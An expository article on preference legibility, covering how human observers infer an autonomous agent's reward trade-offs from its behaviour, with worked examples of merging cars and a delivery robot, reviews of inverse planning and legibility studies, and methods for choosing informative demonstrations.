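# How autonomous agents' behaviour reveals their preferences to human observers

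## What does it mean for an agent's preferences to be legible?

Autonomous agents are systems that choose their own actions, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and language models that carry out tasks. Nearly all of them have to make trade-offs, such as between speed and safety. People who watch an agent form beliefs about its trade-offs and use those beliefs to predict what it will do next. Researchers who study preference legibility ask how accurate these predictions are and how an agent's behaviour could make them more accurate. The subject spans robotics, machine learning and the psychology of how people understand one another's actions.

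*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) begins with a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn, with another car in the way. It could speed up and get in front, but it suddenly brakes and slips in behind. A passenger who knows the car is cautious expects the braking, but a newcomer does not and may well be frightened. The newcomer knew which lane the car was heading for, but not how heavily it weighs safety against saving time.

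### Trade-offs as weights

A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that makes up one stretch of behaviour, here the braking and the lane change. When somebody shows a trajectory to an observer so that the observer learns from it, the trajectory serves as a demonstration. Behind the trajectory stands a reward function, a rule that gives every possible trajectory a score, and the agent tends to choose trajectories that score high. In most of the research on legibility the score is a weighted sum:

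$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory. Each $\phi$ measures a feature that matters to the agent, such as seconds lost or closeness to other cars, and each weight $w$ sets how much that feature matters. The designer can make a feature as complicated as they like, so the form is less restrictive than it looks.

Suppose the merging car's preferences depend on just two features, delay in seconds and closeness to the other car on some scale. Merging ahead causes no delay but gives a closeness of 3. Merging behind delays the car by four seconds and gives a closeness of 1. Both features are bad, so both have negative weights.

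| Weights | Score for merging ahead | Score for merging behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious car: −1 per second, −5 per unit of closeness | −15 | −9 |
| Aggressive car: −1 per second, −1 per unit of closeness | −3 | −5 |

The cautious car brakes and the aggressive car accelerates, even though both use the same formula and features. With these numbers, any car for which a unit of closeness is worse than two seconds of delay will merge behind. The ratio of the weights determines this trade-off, which is how much of one feature the agent gives up for another. Multiplying both weights by ten would multiply every score by ten without changing how the car drives.

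A disposition, such as caution or aggressiveness, is a lasting tendency that follows from the trade-offs an agent makes. An autonomous car's disposition shows in how it merges, overtakes and follows a slow lorry. "Preference" here means only which options the agent chooses over others, as summarised by the weights in its trade-offs. The word does not imply that the car wants anything.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that publishing an agent's reward weights would be enough to make its preferences legible. People find it hard to work out the best behaviour from a list of numbers, particularly when there are many features or when a feature is itself hard to define. Observers also don't need the numbers. Huang and colleagues point out that a passenger who could never write down a car's reward function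 may still understand its trade-offs well enough to know when it will brake.

### How people read behaviour

People assume that others act efficiently to get what they want. If a man walks all the way round a fence to reach a gate, we assume he wanted to get to the gate and saw no shorter way. This habit starts in infancy. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reviews experiments in which infants of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move towards a goal. The infants expected a shape to keep taking the most efficient route even after its surroundings changed.

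Baker and colleagues turned this habit into a calculation. Planning runs from a goal to actions, and an observer has to run it backwards. Bayes' rule does that:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The left side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. On the right, $P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})$ is the probability of those actions if the agent had that goal, and $P(\text{goal})$ is the prior, the observer's belief before seeing any actions. The sign $\propto$ means that the products on the right must be rescaled to add up to 1. To calculate $P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})$, Baker and colleagues assumed an agent that usually takes the best action but sometimes makes mistakes. The agent is more likely to take an action with a better expected result, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how rare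 mistakes are.

The rule also applies when the unknown is a set of weights. Suppose a passenger thinks the car is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive, and expects a cautious car to merge behind nine times in ten and an aggressive one three times in ten. After seeing the car merge behind once, the passenger should be 75% confident that it is cautious (0.9 × 0.5 against 0.3 × 0.5). A second passenger has the same expectations of each type of car but starts out 80% sure that this one is aggressive. The same merge raises that passenger's confidence that the car is cautious from 20% to only 43%. The difference between the two passengers' conclusions comes entirely from their priors.

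Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is good or nearly good by that function. Engineers use it to let machines learn objectives from people. In research on legibility, people infer the machine's objectives instead. Whether people reason this way is an open empirical question, but some seem to. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught participants how two simulated robots behave and sorted the participants by how they reasoned. Those whose reasoning resembled IRL predicted the robots' behaviour best.

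The evidence about goals is older and more detailed. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, sixteen people watched a dot move across a 17-by-9 grid. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in the way. Partway through, the animation paused and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the wall, the position of C, the path and the moment of the pause. The predictions of the best model, in which an agent mostly sticks to its goal but can switch, correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal.

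The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive given that a crude rule, which guesses that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reaches 0.96. The rule and the full calculation give similar answers for most of the animations. They differ when the dot went around the wall, although it could have gone through the gap, and then took steps that fitted A and B equally well. The rule makes A and B about equally likely in these cases, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because the dot would have used the gap to reach B. They were comparing the dot's path with a counterfactual, a path it could have taken but did not.

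In a second experiment, sixteen people judged in retrospect what the dot's goal had been at earlier points on its path, and the best model again matched their judgements more closely than the crude rule did (correlations of 0.95 and 0.91). The gap was much wider in a third experiment, which tested prediction. Twenty-three people saw between one and four complete paths of the same alien and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. A model that allowed for stops on the way correlated with their answers at 0.96, while the crude rule, extended to make predictions, correlated at 0.54. So people apply what they have inferred to new situations, and a rule based on the last visible movement does not explain how they do it.

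The experiments used bare mazes and small groups, and the instructions told participants that they were watching agents with goals. A limit that matters more for a car's passenger is that the models treated the penalty for each step as known. Participants had to infer where the alien was going, but never how much of a detour it would accept to avoid something it disliked.

### Predictability, goal legibility and preference legibility

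Roboticists adopted inverse planning to design movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates legibility from predictability, two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. Its example is a robot arm reaching for one of two objects on a table while a person watches.

Motion is predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would expect it. Let $C[\xi]$ be the cost of a trajectory in the observer's eyes, for instance its length (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). The observer expects the cheapest trajectory from the start $S$ to the goal $G$, and the predictability of any other falls off exponentially with its cost:

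$$\text{Predictability}[\xi] = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

Goal legibility concerns an inference in the opposite direction. The observer does not know the goal and has seen only the first part of the movement, from $S$ to some point $Q$. Motion has high goal legibility if the observer can tell quickly and with confidence where it is going. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G)$$

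where $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$. The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the movement so far with the cost of the best route from the start. A goal for which the movement would have been a long detour becomes improbable. The score for a whole trajectory is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G_R$ while the movement unfolds:

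$$\text{Legibility}[\xi] = \frac{\int P(G_R \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The factor $f(t)$ gives early moments more weight. It can be as simple as the time remaining, $T - t$.

A small calculation shows how a movement can score higher on legibility but lower on predictability. Suppose a hand starts at the origin, with two objects 10 units ahead, one 2 units to the left and the other 2 units to the right. The hand is reaching for the object on the right, cost is path length, and the observer starts with even odds. If the hand heads straight for its target, then after 4 units the observer gives the right-hand object a probability of 62%. If the hand instead swings out to a point 2.5 units to the right and 3.5 ahead, the probability is already 80%, but the whole movement becomes about 6% longer and so less predictable. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot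 motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, which is what their friends would expect but may be hard to read, and make an effort to write clearly when someone else has to read it.

Exaggerating a motion helps observers identify its goal only up to a point. For *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people slow videos of a point moving towards one of two goals and asked them to stop the video once they felt sure which goal it was. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored nothing. Among the 297 people whose answers they kept, exaggerated paths scored higher than the direct path, but scores stopped rising beyond a moderate level of exaggeration. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path before answering. They were more confident with moderate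 exaggeration than with none or with extreme exaggeration. Some highly exaggerated paths made people suspect that the robot was heading for neither goal, a possibility that the formula leaves out.

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) applies goal legibility to sequences of decisions rather than arm movements. Its agent collects apples on a grid. When it acts legibly, it keeps well away from the apples it is not after, even if the direct route would lead past them.

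All of this assumes that the observer knows the cost $C$, which defines what the agent counts as efficient, and is unsure only of the goal or the path. Dragan and Srinivasa name finding the $C$ that each observer expects the robot to minimise as a key challenge. Preference legibility matters when the observer doesn't know the agent's $C$. It is how well observers can infer an agent's trade-offs from its behaviour, tested by how well they then predict the agent in new situations. The newcomer in the merging car understood the goal but was surprised by the braking, because the newcomer's $C$ put more weight on lost time, or less on closeness, than the car's reward function did. Conversely, someone who knows the car's trade-offs perfectly may still be unable to tell whether it is about to take the next exit.

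Terms such as "legible" and "predictable" vary in meaning across the literature, which makes studies hard to compare. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) calls behaviour predictable if an observer can easily guess how an ongoing trajectory will end, whether or not the observer knows the goal. A questionnaire in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023) defines legibility as understanding why the robot moved as it did, a definition closer to preferences than to goals.

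### A robot, a package and some mud

Lee and colleagues use a delivery robot that is simple enough to work out by hand. It carries a package across a grid to a destination, loses 1 point for each action and loses 3 more for each mud tile it crosses. (Their full version adds a recharge station worth 3.5 points.) So

$$R = -1 \times \text{actions} - 3 \times \text{mud tiles}$$

and the one trade-off is that a mud tile is as bad as three extra steps. Say the straight route takes five actions and crosses one mud tile, for a score of −8. If the robot can get round the mud with two extra actions, it scores −7 and makes the detour. If the detour takes four extra actions, the score would be −9, and the robot goes through the mud. A tie at three never comes up, because on a grid like this a detour always adds an even number of steps.

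The observer knows that mud and steps matter but not their weights. Lee and colleagues told participants in their experiment which features counted, and replaced the mud with abstract coloured shapes so that nobody could rely on their existing beliefs about robots and mud.

### Measuring what observers understand

The simplest way to measure legibility is to test whether people can predict what the agent will do. After the demonstrations, Lee and colleagues gave their participants new maps and asked for the best route, which counted as correct only if it was optimal under the robot's reward function. Participants got 86% of the easy maps right and 40% of the hard ones, so scores from different studies are hard to compare without knowing how difficult the tests were. Tracing a route works well on a grid, but few people can drive in someone else's style on request, so Huang and colleagues'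 driving study showed participants four trajectories in each new situation and asked which one was the car's. That question is easier to answer, but a guess is right a quarter of the time.

Right-or-wrong scoring treats all errors alike, whereas regret measures how much worse the observer's predicted trajectory scores than the agent's real one under the agent's own reward function. On the map where the robot goes straight through the mud for −8, an observer who expected the four-step detour has predicted a trajectory worth −9, a regret of 1. An observer who thinks the robot will go far out of its way to avoid mud, and predicts a detour of eight extra steps, has predicted a trajectory worth −13, a regret of 5. Both are wrong about the route, but the first has nearly understood the trade-off between mud and extra steps. Regret also has a limitation. When two very different routes score almost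 the same, an observer can predict the wrong one with hardly any regret, even though a person standing in the robot's path needs to know which route it will take.

Researchers also ask people how confident they are in their answers. In the study by Lee and colleagues, confidence fell as the maps got harder, though the rank correlation was moderate (−0.36). Confidence is most useful when combined with accuracy. Huang and colleagues counted a participant's confidence as positive when the answer was right and negative when it was wrong, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. This scoring seems right for a passenger who may have to decide whether to grab the wheel.

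Self-rated understanding is the easiest measure to collect and the weakest. Typical items, from the user study in *CoRI* (2025), are "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action" and "I understood what the robot was going to do". In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) used the answers of 1,223 people to build a more careful questionnaire, with 26 items in English, German and Italian that cover illegibility, explainability and predictability. It makes ratings comparable between studies. They also warn that people outside the field may not separate legibility from predictability, because people who feel they understand something tend to feel they could have predicted it. Ratings also record only the feeling of understanding, so someone convinced that the delivery robot always avoids mud would agree with both *CoRI* statements until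 the robot drove through a puddle to save four steps.

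## What does a single piece of behaviour reveal about the trade-offs behind it?

A single trajectory rules out some sets of weights but not others. If the delivery robot goes two steps out of its way to avoid a mud tile, its penalty for crossing the mud must be at least as large as its penalty for two extra steps. The mud penalty could still equal that of two steps, three or fifty. Even an observer who reasons perfectly ends up with a range of possible trade-offs, and the width of that range depends on what else the robot could have done.

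### The reward functions that fit a trajectory

The behaviour equivalence class of a trajectory is the set of all reward functions under which that trajectory would be optimal. A trajectory $\xi$ is optimal if no alternative from the same starting point scores higher. When the score is a weighted sum of features, each alternative $\xi'$ therefore gives one inequality:

$$w_1[\phi_1(\xi)-\phi_1(\xi')] + w_2[\phi_2(\xi)-\phi_2(\xi')] + \dots + w_n[\phi_n(\xi)-\phi_n(\xi')] \ge 0$$

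A set of weights belongs to the class if it satisfies the inequality for every alternative. Each set of weights is a point in a space with one axis for each feature. Each inequality divides that space in two through the origin and rules out one side, and the class is the region that remains after applying them all.

For the delivery robot, let $w_a$ be the weight on each action and $w_m$ the weight on each mud tile. On one map the straight route takes $n$ actions and crosses one mud tile, while a detour takes $n+2$ actions and stays clean. The robot makes the detour, so

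$$(n+2)\,w_a \ge n\,w_a + w_m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w_m \le 2w_a.$$

Both weights are negative, so mud costs at least two actions. On another map the detour would take four extra actions, and the robot drives through the mud instead:

$$n\,w_a + w_m \ge (n+4)\,w_a, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w_m \ge 4w_a.$$

Mud therefore costs at most four actions. The true figure is three, but after both demonstrations every ratio from two to four remains possible.

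The second map in Lee and colleagues' version of this example has two patches of mud. The direct route must cross only one of them, because the robot would lose six points by crossing both and would then prefer a four-action detour. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) reuse the example in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. In the text, they say the crossing gives an upper bound on the penalty for mud, which matches the arithmetic, but in a caption they call it a lower bound.

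Only the ratio of the weights matters, so each possible robot is a direction on a compass whose two axes are the weights. Before the robot moves, all 360 degrees are possible. The robot takes the detour and wastes no actions, which leaves about 27 degrees, and the crossing cuts that to about 13. Lee and colleagues measure how informative a demonstration is in the same way, but with three features the compass becomes a sphere, and they calculate how much of its surface is left.

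The remaining uncertainty matters only on maps where the ratios still possible lead to different routes. Suppose three mud tiles lie across the only short route, and going round them takes eight extra actions. An observer who has settled on a ratio of 2.5 expects the robot to drive through, because the mud is equivalent to only 7.5 extra actions. The robot's real ratio is 3, which makes the mud equivalent to 9, so it goes round. Seeing that detour would raise the lower limit on the ratio from 2 to about 2.7, so an agent that can choose where it demonstrates can narrow the range quickly.

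These inequalities assume an agent that never makes mistakes. If it sometimes does, a trajectory makes some weights less probable without excluding them. Suppose a robot errs in the way Baker and colleagues assumed, with $\beta = 1$, and the detour takes four extra actions. The robot crosses the mud 73% of the time if mud is as bad for it as three extra actions, and 12% of the time if mud is as bad as six. After one crossing, the odds that mud is as bad as three actions rather than six are about six times higher, whereas the strict inequality would have ruled out six.

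### Situations that reveal nothing

A cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty motorway. Closeness to other cars is zero on every trajectory the car could take, so the weight it puts on closeness is multiplied by zero in every inequality. After an hour of this, a passenger would be no better able to predict how the car will merge.

Behaviour also reveals little about trade-offs when one option has no disadvantage compared with the others. If two routes are equally short and only one is muddy, any robot with even a slight preference against mud will take the clean one, so the observer learns that the robot prefers to avoid mud but not how strongly.

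The starting point alone can determine how much a demonstration reveals. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a small grid of white and grey cells, on which an agent starting from the top right cell goes around a grey one. The weights consistent with this path are exactly those consistent with a complete description of what the agent would do from every cell. A path from a less useful starting cell is consistent with many weights.

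A forced choice is easier to misread. Suppose a band of mud runs across the whole map, so that every route to the destination crosses it. The robot drives through, but so would a robot that weighs mud a hundred times more heavily, so the crossing sets no upper limit on how strongly the robot avoids mud. To an observer who doesn't check the other routes, the robot seems indifferent to mud.

### What people read into turns and compromises

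Li, Scalise and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Critical Points in Trajectories*, tested how well people read paths of this kind. They drew maps of parks, half grass and half rock, with a robot's path running from left to right. Some robots preferred one terrain, losing 1 point on each tile of it and 10 on each tile of the other. Other robots had no preference. The maps varied in two respects:

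- **Turns.** The path changed direction zero, two or four times.
- **Compromises.** At a compromise, the robot enters a tile of the terrain it avoids although a better tile is next to it, because the route as a whole is still the best one. Paths had either none or four, which was a fifth of their length. Li and colleagues created them by laying a line of the avoided terrain across the map from top to bottom, so the robot had to cross somewhere.

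Six maps showed a robot with a preference and ten showed a robot without one. A robot with no preference cannot compromise, so on those ten maps the researchers instead varied the mix of terrain along the path. The mix was either half and half, or one-fifth of one terrain and four-fifths of the other, as if the robot had compromised. The researchers also varied whether each turn took the robot onto the same terrain as the tile straight ahead or onto the other terrain.

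Ninety people recruited online saw all 16 maps. After each, they moved sliders to show how strongly the robot preferred or avoided each terrain and drew the path they expected it to take on a new map. They also rated their confidence in the drawing from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues scored each drawing by dividing the cost of the best path by the cost of the drawn one, so a perfect prediction scores 1. For robots with a preference, the average scores were:

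| Turns in the path | No compromises | Four compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Two turns improved accuracy a great deal. Two more made no difference when the path had no compromises, but they recovered some of the lost accuracy when it had four compromises. The low score for straight paths is what we would expect from the inequalities. A robot that drives straight to its goal over grass may prefer grass or may just be taking the shortest route.

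Turns don't prove that a robot has a preference either. Li and colleagues point out that a robot with no preference could turn at arbitrary places and still stay on grass throughout. But with rock covering half the map, such a robot would rarely avoid all of it by luck. Participants seem to have reasoned this way, which works well as long as the robot does have a preference.

When the robot had no preference, both turns and apparent compromises made predictions worse. The average score was 0.99 after a straight path over an even mix of terrain, and 0.83 after a path over an uneven mix with four turns, each onto the other terrain. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because all shortest paths are equally good for an indifferent robot, which makes the scores higher. Turns onto a different terrain misled people more than turns onto the same one, presumably because they looked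 more like choices. The slider ratings mostly followed the same pattern, but on straight paths people recognised the lack of preference better when the mix of terrain was uneven.

When the robot had a preference, seeing it compromise made people's drawings less accurate but raised their confidence, for instance from 2.81 to 3.17 on straight paths. Li and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people who had never seen the robot cross rock felt unsure what it would do if it had to. Their doubt was reasonable, but the extra confidence was misplaced, because neither a path that avoids rock entirely nor a forced crossing puts an upper limit on how strongly the robot prefers to avoid rock.

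A compromise can show how strong a preference is, so Li and colleagues' study does not show that agents should hide their compromises. In the mud example, the observer learns that the penalty for mud is at most four actions only because the robot crosses mud it could have avoided. In the study, the compromises were forced and one terrain carried ten times the penalty of the other, so it mainly tested whether people could tell which terrain the robot preferred, not how strongly. The study also used only one map for each combination of turns and compromises, and everyone saw the maps in the same order, so quirks of individual maps and practice may account for part of the differences.

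### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some ambiguity remains however long the observer watches. Behaviour can't reveal the scale of the weights, but this is harmless because the scale has no effect on behaviour. Setting all weights to zero also satisfies every inequality, because all trajectories then tie. Lee and colleagues fix the scale and rule out the all-zero solution by requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1.

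A less obvious ambiguity arises when the observer does not know what form the reward function takes. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Choose any function $h$ that attaches a number to each situation, and define a new reward:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent receives a bonus when it enters a situation and loses that bonus when it leaves. Along any trajectory, all the bonuses cancel except those at the two ends, so the agent's behaviour does not change.

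In Lee and colleagues' study, the delivery robot is penalised when it moves out of a mud tile. If $h$ is −3 on mud and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 1$, the penalty moves from leaving the mud to entering it. A robot penalised on leaving and a robot penalised on entering take identical routes on any trip that starts and ends on dry ground. They differ when they must choose between delivering to a muddy doorstep and delivering to a dry one two steps further on. The robot penalised on leaving chooses the muddy doorstep, because its trip ends there and it never incurs the penalty. The robot penalised on entering walks the two extra steps.

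*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that more data of the same kind doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, in a fixed environment, behaviour also leaves open the rewards in situations the agent never enters. Changing the environment does help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided that the consequences of actions differ enough between them. Preference legibility depends on predictions in new environments, and the paper warns that a reward function can get these wrong even if it fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

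An observer who knows which features count can rule out most choices of $h$, because those would add a reward for something else. Lee and colleagues' participants had this advantage, unlike a pedestrian watching an unfamiliar robot.

### What an agent prefers and how well it plans

A car that brakes and merges behind another car may be cautious, or it may be an aggressive car whose poor software failed to find the gap in front. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can never distinguish between these explanations. They write about machines that infer what humans want, but the same mathematics applies when humans observe machines.

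Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to do in every situation. The observer sees only the policy, $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward function. Changing the environment doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows the entire policy.

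Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably identify its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function, and they find that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. In one, the agent has no preferences and the planner just follows the policy. In another, the reward function gives a point for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Worse, any sensible explanation has an almost equally simple mirror image, in which the reward function is reversed and the planner seeks the lowest score instead of the highest, so the behaviour stays the same. The cautious car then becomes a car that values closeness to other cars and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve it.

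The weaker part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's further conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is, that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from biases. But these points show only that the sensible explanation is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it might use real preferences and real biases. One can also object that the same reasoning would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it works well, because a physicist could "explain" every event in history by writing all of them into the initial conditions of the universe.

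Both objections have answers. The sensible explanation has to produce both the behaviour and a measure of how far each choice falls short of the agent's own standards, so its program must be longer unless that measure follows easily from the behaviour. Theories in physics can be tested by their predictions, but here the rival explanations all predict the same behaviour. The dispute about complexity remains open, but the mirror image does not depend on it and is enough to show that simplicity cannot settle even whether an agent seeks something or avoids it.

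People still judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. One such assumption is that agents act efficiently. The distinction between preferences and planning matters to a passenger when the car's planning changes. If a software update makes the car better at finding gaps, it will still brake if it used to brake out of caution, but it will accelerate if it used to brake because it missed the gap.

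An agent's beliefs add another unknown. A delivery robot may drive through mud because it gives little weight to avoiding mud or because its camera doesn't detect it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much uncertainty about an agent's model of the world remains after observing its behaviour, and what that implies for predicting its actions in unfamiliar conditions.

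### Self-interest and concern for others

When agents act together, an observer may also want to know whose benefit an action serves. A robot that holds a door for another robot may earn points for holding doors, or it may count the other robot's progress as partly its own. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by giving agent $i$, in a group of $n$, the reward

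$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own, intrinsic reward and $\lambda_i$ is its level of altruism. At 0 the agent ignores the others, at 1 it gives their average reward as much weight as its own, and negative values mean that it works against them.

Within a single group, a change in an agent's level of altruism $\lambda_i$ can produce the same behaviour as a change in what the agent itself values. Observing the agent with a new partner can distinguish the two. If the robot keeps holding the door for a partner that never uses it, concern for the partner can't be the reason. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two different groups reveals its level of altruism exactly and its intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if and only if changing partners alters the consequences of its actions enough. The proof assumes that the agents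 know one another's rewards and that each is equally altruistic towards all the others.

In simulations, seeing several groups instead of one usually made inference much more accurate, but the size of the improvement depended on the method. One test used random three-player games and an error scale on which 1 means random guessing. With the same total number of demonstrations, the best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 when it saw several groups and 0.352 when it saw one. A second method did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), though it was less reliable in four-player games. So several groups are necessary for a guarantee, but a method that starts from reasonable assumptions about likely rewards can sometimes get close with one. In a simulated kitchen where two of three mildly uncooperative chefs worked each shift, seeing all three pairings cut the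 error for altruism from 0.076 to 0.008. Computers made all of these inferences, so it is unknown whether people watching a team of robots would benefit as much from seeing them regrouped.

### Agents that are still learning

When an agent learns as it acts, its early actions may reflect ignorance rather than preference. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what a predictor can infer from watching such a learner, which is a person in their examples. The answer depends on how the learner makes mistakes.

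Suppose first that the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then identify good actions by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one, but it cannot work out how much better they are than the alternatives. If a learner takes the same action every time, that action might be the only one worth anything, or all the actions might be equally good, and the observer cannot tell which, however long it watches.

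The predictor can do better if the learner's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the learner favours actions it rates more highly, choosing each with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{estimated value})$, and its estimates become accurate with time. The predictor can then infer the values from how often the learner chooses each action, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on the predictor's total error. If the learner improves fast enough, the average error shrinks towards zero. It is still a conjecture that the predictor can match the learner's choice probabilities equally well.

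The delivery robot shows why mistakes can be informative. A flawless robot's behaviour reveals only that the penalty for mud is equivalent to between two and four actions. A robot with $\beta = 1$, tested many times on the map with the four-action detour, crosses the mud 73% of the time. The logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, is 1, so crossing is better than the detour by one point, and the penalty must be three actions. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can still find the penalty by also testing the robot on the map with the two-action detour. There the robot avoids the mud 73% of the time, the same rate at which it crosses on the first map, so the penalty is halfway between two and four actions.

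This precision requires many repetitions, an observer who is right about how the agent errs, and an agent that sometimes tries the worse options. The guarantee from Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies only once the learner has taken every action at least once, and it weakens when some actions remain rare.

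## How can an agent choose the demonstrations that reveal most?

People act differently when they want someone to learn from watching them. In two experiments reported in *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that participants changed their behaviour when teaching a task instead of just doing it, much as a Bayesian model of teaching predicted. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) programs learned better from the teaching demonstrations, even standard programs that treat every demonstration as ordinary behaviour.

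An autonomous agent can choose its demonstrations too. In machine teaching, a teacher that already knows the right answer picks examples using a model of how the learner learns. Here the teacher is the agent or its designer, the learner is a person, and the right answer is the agent's true set of weights, $w^*$.

### Searching for informative situations

The car in Huang and colleagues' study never drives differently in order to teach. It always takes the best trajectory under its own weights, and an algorithm chooses the situations in which people see it drive. The method has four parts:

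1. The observer starts with a prior $P(w)$ over the weights.
2. An observer model supplies $P(\xi \mid w)$, which is how probable the observer would find trajectory $\xi$ if the weights were $w$. After $n$ demonstrations, the observer's belief is

$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid w)$$

3. For each available situation, the algorithm works out what the car would do and how seeing it would change this belief. It looks for the set of situations that makes $w^*$ most probable.
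4. Trying every set would take too long, because there are more than $10^{36}$ ways to choose ten situations from the 21,216 in the study. The algorithm is therefore greedy. It picks the best single situation, then the best one to add to it, and so on up to ten, and stops early if no addition helps.

The delivery robot shows how this works on a small scale. Suppose an observer thinks that a mud tile could be as bad as 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 5, 7 or 9 extra actions, all equally likely. The true figure is 3. The designer has four maps, and on each the robot must either cross some mud or take a detour:

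| Mud tiles on the short route | Extra actions for the detour | What the robot does | Candidates left after this map alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Takes the detour | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | Crosses the mud | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | Takes the detour | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | Crosses the mud | 4 |

The greedy algorithm starts with the last map, which leaves four candidates (1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3) and so raises the probability of the right answer from one in eight to one in four. It then adds the map with the eight-action detour, which rules out all of these except 3. The two maps with a single mud tile would have left three candidates.

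Greedy selection can go wrong when two demonstrations are weak separately but powerful together. The loss is limited here because each demonstration rules out the same candidates whenever it is shown. Earlier demonstrations may already have ruled out some of them, so a demonstration never removes more candidates later than it would have earlier. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. By a 1978 theorem, greedy selection then rules out at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as many candidates as the best set of the same size.

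This guarantee covers the number of wrong candidates removed, not the observer's final confidence. In the example, the best pair of maps removes all seven wrong candidates, but the theorem guarantees only five. If only five were removed, the observer would give the right answer a probability of one-third. Huang and colleagues make the argument only for observers who rule candidates out completely and start with all of them equally likely.

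### Exact and approximate observers

An exact observer rules out every set of weights under which the observed trajectory is not optimal. On a grid, many sets of weights lead to the same route, so several usually remain. A car can vary its speed and steering continuously, so nearly any change in the weights alters its path at least slightly. An exact observer therefore needed only one example to identify the weights of Huang and colleagues' car among all the candidates.

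No passenger could do this, because people can't tell a perfect trajectory from a nearly perfect one. Huang and colleagues therefore built six models of approximate observers. Each model compares what the car did with what it would have done under a candidate set of weights. The models combine two ways of reacting to a mismatch with three ways of measuring it.

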